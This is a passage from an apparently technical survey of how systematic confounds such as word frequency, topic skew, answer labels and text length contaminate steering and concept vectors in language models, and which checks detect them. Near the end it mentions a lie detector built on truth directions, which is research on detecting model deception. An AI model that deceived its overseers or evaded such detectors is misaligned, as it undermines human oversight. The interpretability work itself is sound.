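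Valentini and colleagues changed frequency far more. They deleted sentences containing *he* from Wikipedia until only 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences were left, while *she* stayed almost as common as before. They then trained three kinds of word vectors on each version. For about 4,400 other words, they calculated the cosine with *she* minus the cosine with *he*, a common measure of gender association. If the word vectors are first scaled to length one, this score is the dot product of a word's vector with the difference between the *she* and *he* vectors, so the experiment tests how a direction from a single pair behaves as the pair's frequency gap grows.

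The effect differed between methods. In word2vec, it was confined to the most common target words. In FastText, which also uses parts of words, making *he* rarer raised the scores of all words until every group of words looked female on average. In GloVe, common words moved toward whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved toward the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*.

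These reversals required extreme gaps. In the last version, *she* was about 330 times as common as *he*, an imbalance a hundred times the size of the original and in the other direction. A second experiment suggests that frequency also matters in less extreme conditions. Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order, which destroys meaning but preserves frequency. Similarities between vectors trained on this text still depended on frequency, and frequency dominated the two directions in which the vectors varied most. The dependence appeared in all 78 combinations of methods and settings they tried.

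### Frequency in the output vectors of language models

Word2vec and GloVe are not language models in the modern sense, so findings about them may not carry over to unembedding vectors. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) examines these vectors in BERT and GPT-2. Both models add a fixed vector to their final hidden state just before comparing it with each output word's vector. Because the added vector never changes, it favors the same words in every context.

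Kobayashi and colleagues found that the fixed vector favors common words. In GPT-2 small, its dot product with a word's output vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. Deleting it flattened the model's predictions, putting too much probability on rare words, and raised the divergence between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so the fixed vector does much less to favor common words in those models.

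They also trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts from machine learning papers. The correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The same pairs can therefore give a different frequency direction after further training.

LLaMA-2 has no such fixed vector, but it still has to give common tokens more probability than rare ones. The equation for the choice between two tokens shows where that preference must appear. Averaging it over many contexts gives

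λ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = average over contexts of log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)]

where λ̄ is the mean context vector. Averaging over the pairs as well gives λ̄·d̄ on the left and the mean log ratio for all the pairs on the right. Suppose the female tokens are typically half as probable as their male partners. Then λ̄·d̄ must equal log ½, or about −0.69, and the averaged direction must have a component along the mean context vector that produces this value.

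This argument requires no assumption about linear effects, and it holds for any model that scores tokens by this dot product alone. Its one gap is that the average log ratio is not the same as the log ratio of total counts, because a word gets most of its occurrences from the few contexts in which it is likely. The two should usually have the same sign, but a researcher would need to check. They can easily measure the average log ratio by running the model on ordinary text, without the original training data. The argument does not cover steering vectors from middle layers, because the model does not compare those activations directly with the unembedding vectors.

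### A topic imbalance planted in the prompts

For prompts, the best evidence comes from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which tested the effect of skewing the topics of the examples. The steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix of topics to 0.306 when about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Both datasets were the same size, so the comparison isolates the imbalance.

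Subtracting the mean over all concepts from each concept's mean activation cancels a topic that is equally common in every concept's examples. Only an imbalance between the target concept's examples and those of the other concepts can remain.

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. It is low if any one of the ratings is low.

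The researchers then deleted the topic from the skewed vector. With u for the topic direction, scaled to length one, and δ for the steering vector, they used

δ − u(u·δ)

which leaves nothing along u. The score rose to 0.583. Since the deletion changed only the component along u, that component must have caused the damage. The skewed examples still contained a usable concept direction, even though it made up only about 28% of the vector's squared length.

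The repaired vector scored slightly higher than the one from the natural mix. The natural mix may also have contained some topic imbalance, but a difference of 0.018 over ten concepts could also be chance.

Real datasets are probably less affected than the one in this experiment, because few have 90% of a concept's examples on one topic. The researchers also formed the topics by clustering the instructions' activations, so topic strongly affects the activations. A skew in a property that barely affects them would do less harm.

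### Success and failure with different labels

The confound in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* arose unintentionally, from the model's mistakes. The model had to decide whether one statement implies another ("entailment") or rules it out ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" rules out "Alice is married to Alice".

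Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It was nearly perfect on rules where that is correct, and it missed all 4,957 contradictions in a test set of 16,384 items. The researchers tried to correct this with a steering vector, the mean activation for successes minus the mean for failures at layer 13 of 16. On a contradiction, the model succeeds by writing "contradiction" and fails by writing "entailment", so the two groups differ in the label as consistently as they differ in success.

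When the researchers applied the vector only to the rules that call for "contradiction", accuracy on them rose from zero to 100%. In a test they call cross-rule transfer, they then applied it to 500 items whose correct answer is "entailment". If the vector had improved reasoning, accuracy on these items should not have fallen, but it dropped from 99.6% to 40.4%, and every wrong answer was "contradiction".

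Further tests also suggest that the vector acts on the label:

- Adding it only at the final label token produced the full improvement. Adding it only while the model wrote out its reasoning produced none.
- Adding a constant to the label's score, with no change to the activations, gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks.
- In Qwen-3.5-9B, whose vector pushes toward "entailment", the same procedure reduced false contradictions from 270 to 129 out of 500.

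Replacing the mean with the first principal component, the direction in which the success and failure activations vary most, did not help. Accuracy on the entailment items still fell to 44.2%, almost as low as before. This method picks out the largest difference in the data, so if that difference is the label, it will pick out the label too. Vectors from a standard collection of natural, rather than artificial, sentence pairs had the same problem and lowered accuracy to 35.4% on items that the model had mostly answered correctly.

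The study contains two conflicting descriptions of its successes and failures. The discussion of its controls says that almost all the successes were entailment items and almost all the failures were contradiction items. An appendix says that each group had 100 contradiction items and that the successes came from prompts containing worked examples. The appendix fits the results better, because the successes end in "contradiction", the label the vector pushes toward, only if they are contradiction items. But it also implies a second systematic difference between the groups, since the failures apparently came from prompts without worked examples.

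The account of weaker steering is also inconsistent. According to the main text, no strength restores the contradictions without harming the entailment items. But the accompanying results show perfect accuracy on the source task at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength the researchers chose. The fall to 40.4% may therefore overstate the damage that weaker steering would do.

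As a control, the researchers shuffled the success and failure labels at random, recomputed the vector, and found that it still turned every answer into "contradiction". They attribute this to the confound, but random shuffling should spread both kinds of item evenly over the two groups and so remove any systematic difference. That leaves a small random difference, which they then scaled up to full length. If activations vary mostly along the label direction, this difference will lie mostly along it too, pointing toward "contradiction" in some shuffles and "entailment" in others.

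### Answer letters after balancing

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) shows that an even split does not always make a property irrelevant. The researchers built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues did, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. In each dataset, they randomly assigned the letters "A" and "B" so that each marked the target behavior equally often. They also balanced "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. The mean gap in the answer token was therefore zero.

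They then measured how well each vector worked on individual questions. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how much the model preferred the target answer over the other, and fitted a line to the results. The slope of this line is the question's steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behavior, which happened for almost half of the questions in several datasets.

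The answer token predicted much of this variation in many datasets. In a corrigibility dataset, the vector worked better when "B" marked the behavior, while in a self-awareness dataset it worked better when "A" did. "Yes" generally worked better than "No". In other datasets, most of the variation had no known explanation.

A steady gap cannot account for these results, because the researchers had removed it. One possible explanation is that the size of the difference between "A" and "B" depends on which letter marks the behavior. Suppose the size is 1.2 when "A" marks it and 0.8 when "B" does (invented numbers). The two contributions are then +1.2 and −0.8, so an even split leaves an average of +0.2 in favor of "A". The same problem arises when frequency has a nonlinear effect, because the effects of the frequency gaps do not cancel even though the gaps average to zero.

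Another explanation is that the vector does not encode the letters, and the model responds to it more strongly when the answer is in one position than in the other. Tan and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations. Measuring the vector's component along the direction from "B" to "A" could do so, because that component should be near zero if only the response differs.

### Causes and correlations

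Among these cases, only the planted-topic experiment shows a systematic gap contaminating the direction and making steering worse. The researchers created the gap, and deleting the topic direction restored steering performance.

Wang and colleagues and Valentini and colleagues showed through retraining that frequency causes changes in a difference vector. They altered one pair at a time in older kinds of word vectors, so their results establish an effect on individual pairs but not a consistent gap across a list. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted the fixed vector in GPT-2 and showed that it makes common words more probable, but the link between its direction and word frequency is only a correlation.

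In the label study, the steering vector clearly caused the false contradictions. The imbalance between successes and failures is a plausible reason, but this is an inference, because the researchers did not build a vector from balanced groups for comparison. Tan and colleagues assigned letters at random, so we can conclude that the letter itself affects how well steering works, but there is no systematic gap.

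The frequency overlap in LLaMA-2 is only a correlation, because Park and colleagues used the same pairs under both inner products. The length gaps in BATS are even weaker evidence, because they show which side of the pairs tends to be longer but not whether length affects the difference vectors.

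## What common checks can and cannot detect

In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applies both terms to quantities fitted to data, where an estimate is reliable if it barely changes on resampled data and valid if it captures the intended concept.

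The random terms e_i can make an averaged direction less reliable, while the systematic confound b can make it less valid. Most of the common checks test only reliability. Let m = w + b, so that every difference vector is d_i = m + e_i. These vectors are the same however m divides into concept and confound, so any check that uses only difference vectors from one source must give the same result whether m is pure concept or a mixture.

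### Leave-one-out projection

Park and colleagues tested whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. They left out one pair, averaged the difference vectors of the others, and projected the left-out pair's difference vector onto that average. If the average had included the pair, its own quirks would have raised its projection. They repeated this for every pair and compared the results with projections of 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's pairs had clearly higher projections than the random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*.

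The expected dot product of the excluded pair with the average of the others is

E[d_i · d̄₋ᵢ] = ‖w + b‖² = ‖w‖² + 2w·b + ‖b‖²

The random terms do not change the expected projection, because the excluded pair's term is independent of the others. They only spread the projections around it. For random word pairs the expected projection is zero, since either word is equally likely to come first. A pass therefore shows that w + b is not zero, but pairs with no concept in common would also pass if they shared a large enough confound. In the running example, where w has length 1 and b has length 0.5 at right angles to it, the expected projection is 1.25, of which the confound contributes 0.25.

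A stricter comparison would use random pairs with the same gap as the real ones, such as pairs whose second word is rarer by the same factor. If the confound's effect is linear, the random pairs' mean difference is b, and their expected dot product with the average is b·(w + b), or 0.25 in the example. Only the excess over that value would be evidence for the concept.

Marinov and colleagues repeated the original check for their 28 language contrasts. In Qwen3-4B, real pairs again projected higher than random ones, although only weakly for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Their German contrasts show that a direction can pass this check and still include a confound. German nouns begin with a capital letter, so French *ami* and German *Freund* differ in capitalization as well as language. The German directions overlap with the capitalization direction, which Marinov and colleagues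 attribute to spelling conventions. Capitalization is a confound here because a list of German verbs and adjectives, which are normally not capitalized, would avoid this difference.

They also argue that similar results across many contrasts and three models make it unlikely that quirks of individual words explain everything. That is reasonable, but agreement across models can't rule out systematic confounds such as the capitalization of German nouns, which is in the input to every model.

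### Split-half agreement and bootstrap intervals

*Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) describes split-half reliability in its original setting, comparing scores on two halves of a test. For averaged directions, the expected cosine between the halves is ‖w + b‖²/(‖w + b‖² + 2V/n). Random error lowers this agreement by increasing V, while a confound b at right angles to w raises it by making w + b longer.

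Scherbakov and colleagues used split halves to test whether related concepts have distinguishable directions, a question this check is well suited to. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the noise between halves. The directions are therefore distinct, though differences in their confounds could account for part of the separation.

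A bootstrap estimates random error from a single list. The researcher repeatedly draws n pairs from the list with replacement and averages them, and the spread of these averages gives an interval. Every resample contains b in full, so the interval surrounds w + b. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, computes a stability score from the angles between resampled and reference directions. It correctly treats a high score as a sign of reproducibility.

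Bootstrap cosines can also make the random error look small, because each resample shares many pairs with the full list. The expected cosine between the two averages is about

√((‖w + b‖² + V/n) / (‖w + b‖² + 2V/n))

The bootstrap cosine would be √½, or 0.71, even if the pairs had no common direction. In the running example with V = 25 and ten pairs, it is 0.77, while the average's cosine with w is 0.52. If pairs share templates, the researcher should resample whole templates, because resampling individual pairs makes the interval too narrow.

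These checks are still useful because a direction that fails them is too noisy to interpret, whether or not it is confounded. Braun also found that steering works more reliably when the individual difference vectors agree with their average.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Another common check is to compute the direction from some pairs and test whether it ranks the second member above the first in the remaining pairs. For a direction u of length one, the score of a held-out pair is u·d_i, and its average is u·(w + b). Suppose the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 along w, b and every direction between them. Accuracy is then highest when u points along w + b. In the running example, the contaminated direction ranks 87% of held-out pairs correctly and the true concept direction ranks 84% correctly, so choosing between them by held-out accuracy would select the contaminated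 one.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept vectors from trained classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. To demonstrate this, the researchers compared each vector with a deliberately misaligned one, trained to detect such features from 50 examples that lack the concept. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, raise the same concern about a model that writes molecules as strings of symbols. Its vectors strongly encode string length, so a classifier could predict a chemical property of new molecules partly from length.

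Held-out word analogies, which look for the word nearest to the shifted vector, have a further weakness, because the expected word may already be close to the starting word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ignored the difference vector and returned the starting word's nearest neighbor, which was the right plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. The usual method did better than these baselines in every category, but only the improvement over them is evidence of a shared direction.

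A direction can also be stable, accurate and able to change a model's output while representing the wrong thing. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes a set of pairs meant to contrast texts that have a moral valence with texts that have none. The pairs instead contrasted morally good texts with morally bad ones, and so did the resulting direction. No automated test of separation could reveal the mistake, because a classifier separates opposites perfectly. A study with 31 human raters did reveal it. None of the ten pairs they judged for this concept was clean, although 14 of the 17 concepts passed overall. Reading the pairs is a useful check on meaning, but raters are unlikely to notice a small, consistent difference in word frequency.

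### Shuffled pairs

Shuffled pairs seem a stricter baseline than random words because they use the same words as the real pairs. Fournier and colleagues used this baseline in their pairing consistency score. For each BATS relation, they computed the cosine between every two real difference vectors. They then kept the first words in place, shuffled the second words so that no true pair remained, and computed the cosines again. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the real pairs exceeds one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means the real difference vectors are always more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 0.5 means shuffling has no effect.

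| Relations in word2vec | Mean cosine, real pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and similar | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Shuffling the pairs leaves the average difference vector unchanged, so the shuffled difference vectors still have mean w + b, which includes the confound. For encyclopedic relations such as male and female, the mean cosine after shuffling is 86% of its original value.

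Shuffling changes only the random terms. *France* and *Paris* share associations with wine and French politics, which cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. They don't cancel when *France* is paired with *Beijing*. The size of this effect can be estimated from the cosine between two pairs, which is 1/(1 + V). For inflections, the V estimated from the cosines rises from 2.4 to 8.0 after shuffling, so correct pairing removes about 70% of the random variance. For encyclopedic relations, it removes only about 17%.

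A high score therefore shows that correct partners match better than incorrect ones. Fournier and colleagues wanted to know whether a vector space encodes the step from France to Paris in particular, or only a general difference between countries and capitals. A score near 0.5 does not rule out a concept direction, and no score can reveal a confound. A general difference between two groups of words is enough to make difference vectors parallel. When Fournier and colleagues paired the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another, the mean cosine was 0.260, higher than for the real pairs.

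### Using the gap itself

Suppose a researcher has measured each pair's gap in a confound with a linear effect c per unit. The score of pair i on a direction u is then

u·d_i = u·w + g_i(u·c) + noise

Plotting the scores against the gaps gives a line with slope u·c. Multiplying the slope by the mean gap ḡ gives the confound's contribution to the average score. The researcher should compute each pair's score using a direction computed from the other pairs.

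This check fails if the gap never varies, as with length in the BATS pairs that add *-ment* to a verb, because no slope can be estimated. If the gap does vary, the estimate of its contribution is less precise the less it varies. Suppose 100 pairs have a mean gap of 0.3 and scores with a standard deviation of 1. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.07, the standard error of the estimated contribution is 0.43, which is too large to be useful. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error is 0.04.

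A correlation can also mislead when it pools different kinds of pairs. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined attention heads, components of a language model, whose activity seemed to track unfair answers. The researchers suspected that the heads tracked answer length instead. Across all prompts, score and length correlated at −0.76, which seemed to confirm this. But the groups of prompts differed about 38-fold in mean answer length, and they also differed in wording. Within groups, the correlation reversed. In one group, length explained 1% of the variation in scores, while the correlation between score and unfairness was 0.69. Word pairs can be pooled in the same way, so the slope should be checked separately within each template or type of pair, such as those ending in *-ess*.

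Testing on pairs with the opposite gap makes a stronger contrast. If the female words in the original list are longer, the test set would use pairs such as *uncle* and *aunt* or *stallion* and *mare*. If these pairs reverse the confound completely, their mean difference is w − b, and their expected dot product with the original direction is

(w − b)·(w + b) = ‖w‖² − ‖b‖²

In the running example this is 0.75, compared with 1.25 for pairs from the original source. If the confound were longer than w, the result would be negative and the direction would rank most of the new pairs backwards. When the direction is scaled to length one, the two kinds of pairs differ by 0.45. With a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 100 pairs of each kind to put that difference three standard errors from zero.

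The cross-rule test in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* applies this logic to steering by building a vector from "contradiction" items and testing it on "entailment" items. The proposed protocol starts with tasks the model gets right at least 95% of the time, applies the vector to all of them, and counts how many errors are the suspected label. Tests on unrelated tasks such as trivia would miss the problem because their answers never include either label.

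*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) has datasets suited to testing directions that separate true from false statements. One contains statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another inserts "not". The true statements in the first dataset pair a city with its own country, but adding "not" makes those statements false. A direction that only detected matching names would therefore work on the first dataset and fail on the second.

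### Comparing differently built sets

Researchers often lack measurements of every possible confound, but they can build a second set in a different way, for instance from stories instead of word pairs, and compare the two directions. Suppose each set has its own confound of length 0.5, at right angles to w and to the other confound. With unlimited pairs, the cosine between the directions is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The cosine would be 0.6 if the confounds were opposite and 1 if they were identical.

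Random error also lowers the cosine, so the researcher needs to know how much agreement to expect when the confounds don't differ. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses split-half agreement as a ceiling. It measures the cosine between a direction for the penalty on missed cases and a direction for the penalty on false alarms, then compares that cosine with the agreement between halves of the data for each direction.

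One can also use the cosine between halves, r, to correct for random error. Two independent averages of the full size would have a cosine of about 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.90 if r = 0.82 for both sets. An observed cosine of 0.72 between the sets then corresponds to 0.72/0.90 = 0.8 without random error.

If the difference vectors from two sets have low agreement, the sets may have different confounds, or the model may represent the concept differently in the two kinds of text. High agreement does not prove that the vectors are valid, because both sets may have the same confound. For example, two lists of English gender pairs from different authors would share a frequency gap if female words are rarer in English text generally.

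Comparing two methods on the same pairs is an even weaker check. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on Park and colleagues' pairs and found that the classifiers' weights lined up with the difference vectors. This supports their theory of how the two methods are related, but any confound in the pairs could affect both methods.

A second data source worsens the confounding if it supplies only one side of the contrast. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes datasets for different kinds of reasoning. One dataset offered two answer options and the others offered four, so a classifier could separate the kinds of reasoning by the number of options. The paper recommends reporting how well the same activations predict which dataset a question came from.

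### Effects on properties that should not move

Psychologists use the term discriminant evidence for a lack of correlation between a test and measures of something else. The equivalent check for a steering vector is to add it to the model's activations and measure properties that the concept should not affect. If a property responds to activations along a direction r orthogonal to w, steering with w + b shifts that property in proportion to r·(w + b) = r·b.

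In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviors in three models. They kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they were built for, and scored the steered answers on all 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the tested combinations of vector and behavior showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. Much of the pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, although answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

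Comparing steering vectors does not replace measuring their side effects. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever vector is used for steering, while the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

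Side effects do not prove that the pairs had a confound, since the model may itself link the two behaviors. For example, a thorough answer will usually be longer, even if the vector is exactly w. The evidence for a confound is stronger when the side effect involves a property that can vary independently of the target behavior and the two sides of the pairs measurably differ in that property.

| Check | Sensitivity to random error | Sensitivity to a systematic confound |
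|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out against random pairs | Some: noise widens the spread of projections | None: b raises the projections |
| Split-half agreement | High | None: b can raise the agreement |
| Bootstrap interval | High, if the pairs are independent | None: the interval surrounds w + b |
| Held-out pairs from the same source | Some: a noisy direction can still score well | None: w + b can score better than w |
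| Pairing consistency score | Some: it compares the noise in true and false pairs | None: b is in both |
| Projection against gap | Needs enough pairs | Yes, if the gap is measured and varies |
| Pairs with the opposite gap | Needs enough pairs | Yes, for the confound that is reversed |
| Differently built sets | Noise lowers the agreement | Yes, unless the sets share the confound |
| Properties that should not move | Low: random directions have small effects | Yes, for the properties measured |

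### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, applied several controls to four reported similarities between language models and brains. They used 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their steering vectors were mean differences between a few sentences about a concept, such as Paris, and ten neutral sentences. They imposed four requirements:

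- Choose settings on one part of the data and test them on another.
- Scale each steering vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, so that models of different sizes receive comparable pushes.
- Require the Paris direction to favor words about Paris over words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither.
- Compare the results with shuffled labels or invented concepts, and report bootstrap intervals.

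| Reported finding | Result after the controls |
|---|---|
| Larger models are easier to steer | Steering worked at every size, with no significant trend across Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters |
| Neurons for numbers only rise or fall with magnitude | All models encode magnitude strongly, but some neurons peak at a middle value |
| Chinese and English each depend on separate neurons | Some neurons are language-specific, but which language stands out depends on how one ranks them |
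| Activations contain a linear map of the world | Held in all 17 models |

Changing any one of three choices removed the apparent trend with size: unscaled vectors, a score based only on the first token, or a fixed layer and strength. The world map did not involve steering or selecting neurons, so these choices could not affect it.

The Paris–Tokyo comparison can also remove some systematic confounds. Sentences about either city differ from the neutral ones in similar ways, such as by naming a place. If that shared difference raises the scores of both cities' words equally, it cancels out in the comparison.

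A confound specific to Paris does not cancel. The sentences include "Paris is the capital of France", and the test measures the probability of *Paris*, *France*, *Eiffel* and *French*. A vector that only made those words more likely would pass every control, even if it represented nothing else about the city. Some sentences describe Paris without naming it, but the published example mentions the Eiffel Tower, and *Eiffel* is one of the test words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest leaving the name out of the sentences and testing for the concept without relying on particular words.

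## Balancing pairs so that a gap averages to zero

When a gap has the same sign in most pairs, a researcher can often choose or arrange the pairs so that the mean gap ḡ is zero. The confound then no longer adds ḡ·c to b and contributes only to the random terms. The words in a pair may still differ in frequency or length, but the confound is now idiosyncratic, so averaging can shrink it.

Balancing the pairs adds little noise. Suppose a confound adds +0.5 in every pair. If it instead adds +0.5 in half of the pairs and −0.5 in the other half, the length of b falls from 0.5 to zero, while V rises from 25 to 25.25. Over 1,000 pairs, the confound's part of the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.00025 if the signs are random, or to zero if each sign occurs exactly 500 times.

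### Matching the members of each pair

Matching gives both members of a pair nearly the same value of the confound, so every gap is close to zero. Male and female words can be matched by choosing ones of similar frequency, and a small change in wording can be enough to match prompts. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". An activation recorded at the last word would reflect the difference between *star* and *planet* as well as the difference in truth, so Vicidomini ended every sentence with a period and recorded the activation at that shared token.

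Matching also works when the confound's effect is nonlinear. If both words have a log frequency of 4, any effect that depends only on frequency cancels in their difference.

The main drawback of balancing is that it means discarding pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors from lists of clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for *bank* and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for *treasury*. It dropped pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens, along with pairs that gave away the answer or nearly repeated another pair. Of 500 pairs for each combination of words, about 130 passed all the filters.

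Such a tolerance limits the gap within each pair, but it doesn't make the mean gap zero. If every *bank* list were one token longer than its partner, all the pairs would still pass. Another filter could even favor confounded pairs. It keeps only lists that a classifier can tell apart using the model's activations, and a consistent confound makes that easier.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) describes a more direct way to check a match. The researchers matched two groups of model responses on token count, trying several ways of sorting the counts into bands. They kept the version in which guessing a response's group from its token count alone came closest to chance. In some conditions, this required discarding a substantial part of the data.

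### Counterbalancing the sign of the gap

Counterbalancing accepts gaps within pairs but makes the positive ones cancel the negative ones. The nine male–female pairs from BATS have length gaps that sum to +10 letters, a mean of +1.1. Four more pairs bring the sum to zero:

- *gentleman* and *lady*: −5
- *husband* and *wife*: −3
- *brother* and *sister*: −1
- *uncle* and *aunt*: −1

The researcher keeps all nine original pairs and ends up with thirteen, whereas matching on length would have discarded every one of the nine.

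Counterbalancing requires the confound's effect to be roughly linear, unless the researcher matches each gap with its exact reverse. For example, a pair going from 1 to 3 in log frequency would be matched with a pair going from 3 to 1.

### Weighting the pairs

If the list has too few pairs with the opposite gap, those pairs can count for more. Give pair i the weight a_i, with the weights summing to one, and choose them so that

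Σ_i a_i·g_i = 0

The weighted average Σ_i a_i·d_i then contains nothing from a confound with a linear effect. Its random error is V·Σ_i a_i², which is larger than V/n because a few pairs now have more influence. Let s be the standard deviation of the gaps. The weights that meet the condition with the least random error are

a_i = (1/n)·(1 − ḡ(g_i − ḡ)/s²)

and they leave an effective number of pairs of

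n_eff = n / (1 + ḡ²/s²)

(A regression on the gaps leads to the same weights.)

Suppose a two-valued confound adds a vector of length 1 in 750 pairs and subtracts it in the other 250. The plain average retains half of that vector, the same b of length 0.5 as before, and has a squared error of 0.275. Discarding 500 pairs from the larger group leaves 250 in each group and reduces the squared error to about 0.05. Weighting each pair in the smaller group three times as heavily also balances the groups, but keeps all 1,000 pairs. The weighted average is about as precise as one over 750 equally weighted, balanced pairs, with a squared error of about 0.03.

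Weighting works badly when the gaps hardly vary. If 100 pairs have a mean gap of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the effective number of pairs after weighting is 84. If the standard deviation is 0.07, the effective number is only 5. Some of the weights are also negative, which means subtracting difference vectors that are supposed to represent the concept.

### How many balanced pairs are enough

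Balanced pairs are scarcer, so a researcher may have to choose between a short balanced list and a long confounded one. In the running example, w has length 1, V is 25 and b has length 0.5. The expected squared error is 25/m for m balanced pairs and 0.25 + 25/n for n confounded pairs.

| Confounded pairs n | Expected squared error | Balanced pairs needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.75 | 10 |
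| 100 | 0.50 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0.275 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.2525 | 100 |
| no limit | 0.25 | 101 |

With only ten pairs, balancing hardly matters. With 1,000 available, a balanced list less than a tenth as long is better.

The threshold in the last row follows from setting V/m equal to ‖b‖², the error that remains after unlimited averaging:

m = V/‖b‖²

If the number of balanced pairs exceeds this threshold, they beat any number of confounded ones. Halving the confound's length from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 100 pairs to 400, and doubling it to 1 lowers the threshold to 25. Less noise also lowers the threshold. For the matched stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, V was about 2.75, so a dozen balanced pairs would beat any number of pairs with a confound of length 0.5.

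In practice, balancing usually leaves some of the gap. If the remaining confound has length r, the threshold becomes V/(‖b‖² − r²). Removing only half of the 0.5 raises the threshold from 100 to 133, which is still modest.

The same formulas show when strict filtering is worthwhile. Suppose filters like those of *AutoLexSteer* cut 500 pairs to 130 and remove a confound completely. With V = 25, the random error rises from 0.05 to 0.19, so filtering reduces the total error only if the confound was longer than about 0.38.

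### True statements with and without "not"

Research on how models represent truth has measured one such confound. A direction averaged over plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" could represent truth or only the association between the two names. Adding "not" separates these possibilities because it makes the statement false while the names remain associated.

Negation also reverses the correlation between a statement's truth and its text probability. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that the truth of the plain city statements correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them, while for the negated statements the correlation was −0.63.

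If t is the effect of truth and a is the effect of association, the mean difference between true and false statements is t + a for affirmative statements and t − a for negated ones. Averaging the two differences counterbalances the confound a and leaves t.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used this structure in *Truth is Universal* (2024) to explain why classifiers trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. In several models, they found one direction that separates true from false statements in general, and another that separates them with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements. A lie detector built on the general direction reached 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more realistic ones.

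Vicidomini repeated the comparison with plain averages in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). The metric is AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one.

| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements only | new affirmative statements | 0.981 |
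| Affirmative statements only | negated statements | 0.079 |
| Affirmative and negated combined | negated statements | 0.954 |

The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415. If they are equally long, a is about 1.6 times as long as t. The affirmative direction would then be about 57 degrees from the balanced one, however many statements went into it. A confound of that size lowers the threshold V/‖b‖² to about ten pairs even if V is 25 times the squared length of t.

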